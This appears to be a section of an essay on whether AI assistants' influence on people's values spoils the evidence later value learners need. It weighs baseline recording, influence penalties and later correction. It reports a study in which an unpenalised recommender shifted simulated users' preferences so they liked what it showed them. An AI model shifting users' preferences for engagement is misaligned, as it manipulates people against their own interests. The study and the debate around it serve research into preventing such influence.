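If *s* is 2 points, 100 unbiased, unassisted answers give an error of 0.2. A million assisted answers with a shared bias of 0.1 reduce the error to 0.1, but a shared bias of 0.5 raises it to 0.5. For a small group with only four unassisted answers on record, such as a town's beekeepers, the unassisted error is 1 point, so even heavily biased assisted answers could be an improvement if there were enough of them. Unassisted answers can also be biased, for example because people leave out what they cannot put into words.

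There is little direct evidence that assistants improve people's statements of their values. The study of the chatbot Day did not establish whether the AI's portraits were more accurate than people's own questionnaire answers. A better test would have people describe their values with and without an assistant's help, then check some weeks later which description better predicted their unassisted choices.

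Even if assisted answers are better on average, a learner can measure their bias only by comparing them with other evidence. The case for using them therefore depends on having some unassisted evidence.

### From lost evidence to an order of work

Even if all five premises are true, developers should not necessarily delay assistants. A delay would help only if someone used it to collect evidence and users waited instead of switching to a competitor. It could also harm ambitious alignment, for example by depriving researchers of useful tools and experience with deployed systems.

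Few authors have argued explicitly that evidence about human values should be collected before AI is widely deployed. Dai warns about what aligned systems might do to people. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, starts from the view that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways. It concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. This is a requirement for how the systems behave, and developers could try to meet it whether they collect the evidence before or after wide deployment.

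Arbital recommends building limited systems first and describes coherent extrapolated volition as far too complicated for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI. Under its proposal, a project would first build a system that carries out a limited task, use it to escape immediate danger, and only then attempt the ambitious target with a second AI. This advice does not settle the question for assistants, because an assistant with a billion users might influence many people's values, while a system that did one technical job for a few engineers would not.

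### Recording a baseline first

One policy is to record people's values before wider deployment. Because so many people already use assistants, this now means recording values before a new version is released, or before assistants spread to a country, language or age group where they are still rare. The policy is worthwhile only if assistants would change people's values enough to matter, those changes would appear in later records, and a later value learner would need evidence unaffected by them. It is most valuable where nobody could reconstruct that evidence afterwards.

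Delaying a release for everyone would take a lot of time from users. If a new version saved each of 1.2 billion users ten minutes a week, they would lose 2.6 billion hours during a three-month delay. Interviewing 10,000 people for five hours each would take 50,000 hours, and another 10,000 kept on the old version for a year would lose about 87,000. For adults, then, a developer could get most of the benefit of a delay by interviewing a sample and releasing the new version gradually.

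### Limiting the influence

Developers could instead build assistants that influence people less. The case for this policy depends mainly on the first two premises, because people have reason to avoid large unwanted influence even if no AI learns from their data.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a version of it for systems that choose which items users see. They trained a model on users' past choices to predict, before a new recommender is deployed, how it would change users' preferences. They then compared the predicted changes with "safe shifts", which designers have some reason to trust. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another, which they call natural, is the change that would occur if the recommender showed items at random.

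The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three ratings of the items it leads users to choose, one based on their preferences at the time, one on their initial preferences and one on their natural preferences. Both recommenders were trained to plan ahead, and the table shows averages over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Preferences used to rate the items | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
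| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender changed users so that they liked what it showed them, even though they would not have liked it before. With the penalty, it served all three sets of preferences, but engagement fell by 30 per cent. When Carroll and colleagues trained both recommenders on a learned model of users instead of the simulated users themselves, the penalty reduced engagement by 14 per cent. A company that earns money from engagement might resist either loss.

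Carroll and colleagues simulated the users and designed the setting so that a recommender would gain by shifting their preferences. The method also needs an assumption about how people's choices reveal what they want. The method would be harder to apply to an assistant, because an assistant that answered at random would be useless as a baseline. Developers could compare an assistant with a mixture of many others, but this would miss any influence they all share. A penalty on shifts beyond the safe ones could also discourage good changes, such as a user becoming less prejudiced.

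Limiting influence could delay each release while developers predicted and tested its effects. If they skipped this step, they would not know whether the penalty worked on real people.

### Proceeding and correcting later

Developers could also continue as they are and deal with any damage when they build an ambitious system. If assistants' effects are small, never reach the data or don't matter, there will be nothing to correct. Otherwise, the policy works only if the fourth premise is false and people can still remove the influence then. Supporters can point out that the shift after a neutral conversation faded within minutes, and that future researchers will have better tools. People would also keep the benefits of assistants in the meantime.

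The policy also depends on having time to notice a mistake. Petersen warns that, with a superintelligent system, "our first trial (and error) is likely to be our last". He is discussing the mix of values that developers give such a system, but influenced data could cause the same kind of mistake. The correction would therefore have to come before anyone gave the system much power, and it would still depend on someone having kept records and old models, and run trials, years earlier.

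The policies can work together for most adults, since a company can release an assistant, limit its influence and keep a comparison group at the same time. Combining them is harder for children. In a country where few children use assistants, a developer could introduce one in randomly chosen districts and delay it in the others. To learn how growing up with the assistant affects people's values, researchers would have to keep it out of the waiting districts for ten years or more. If it were a good tutor, children in those districts would miss most of its benefit to their schooling.
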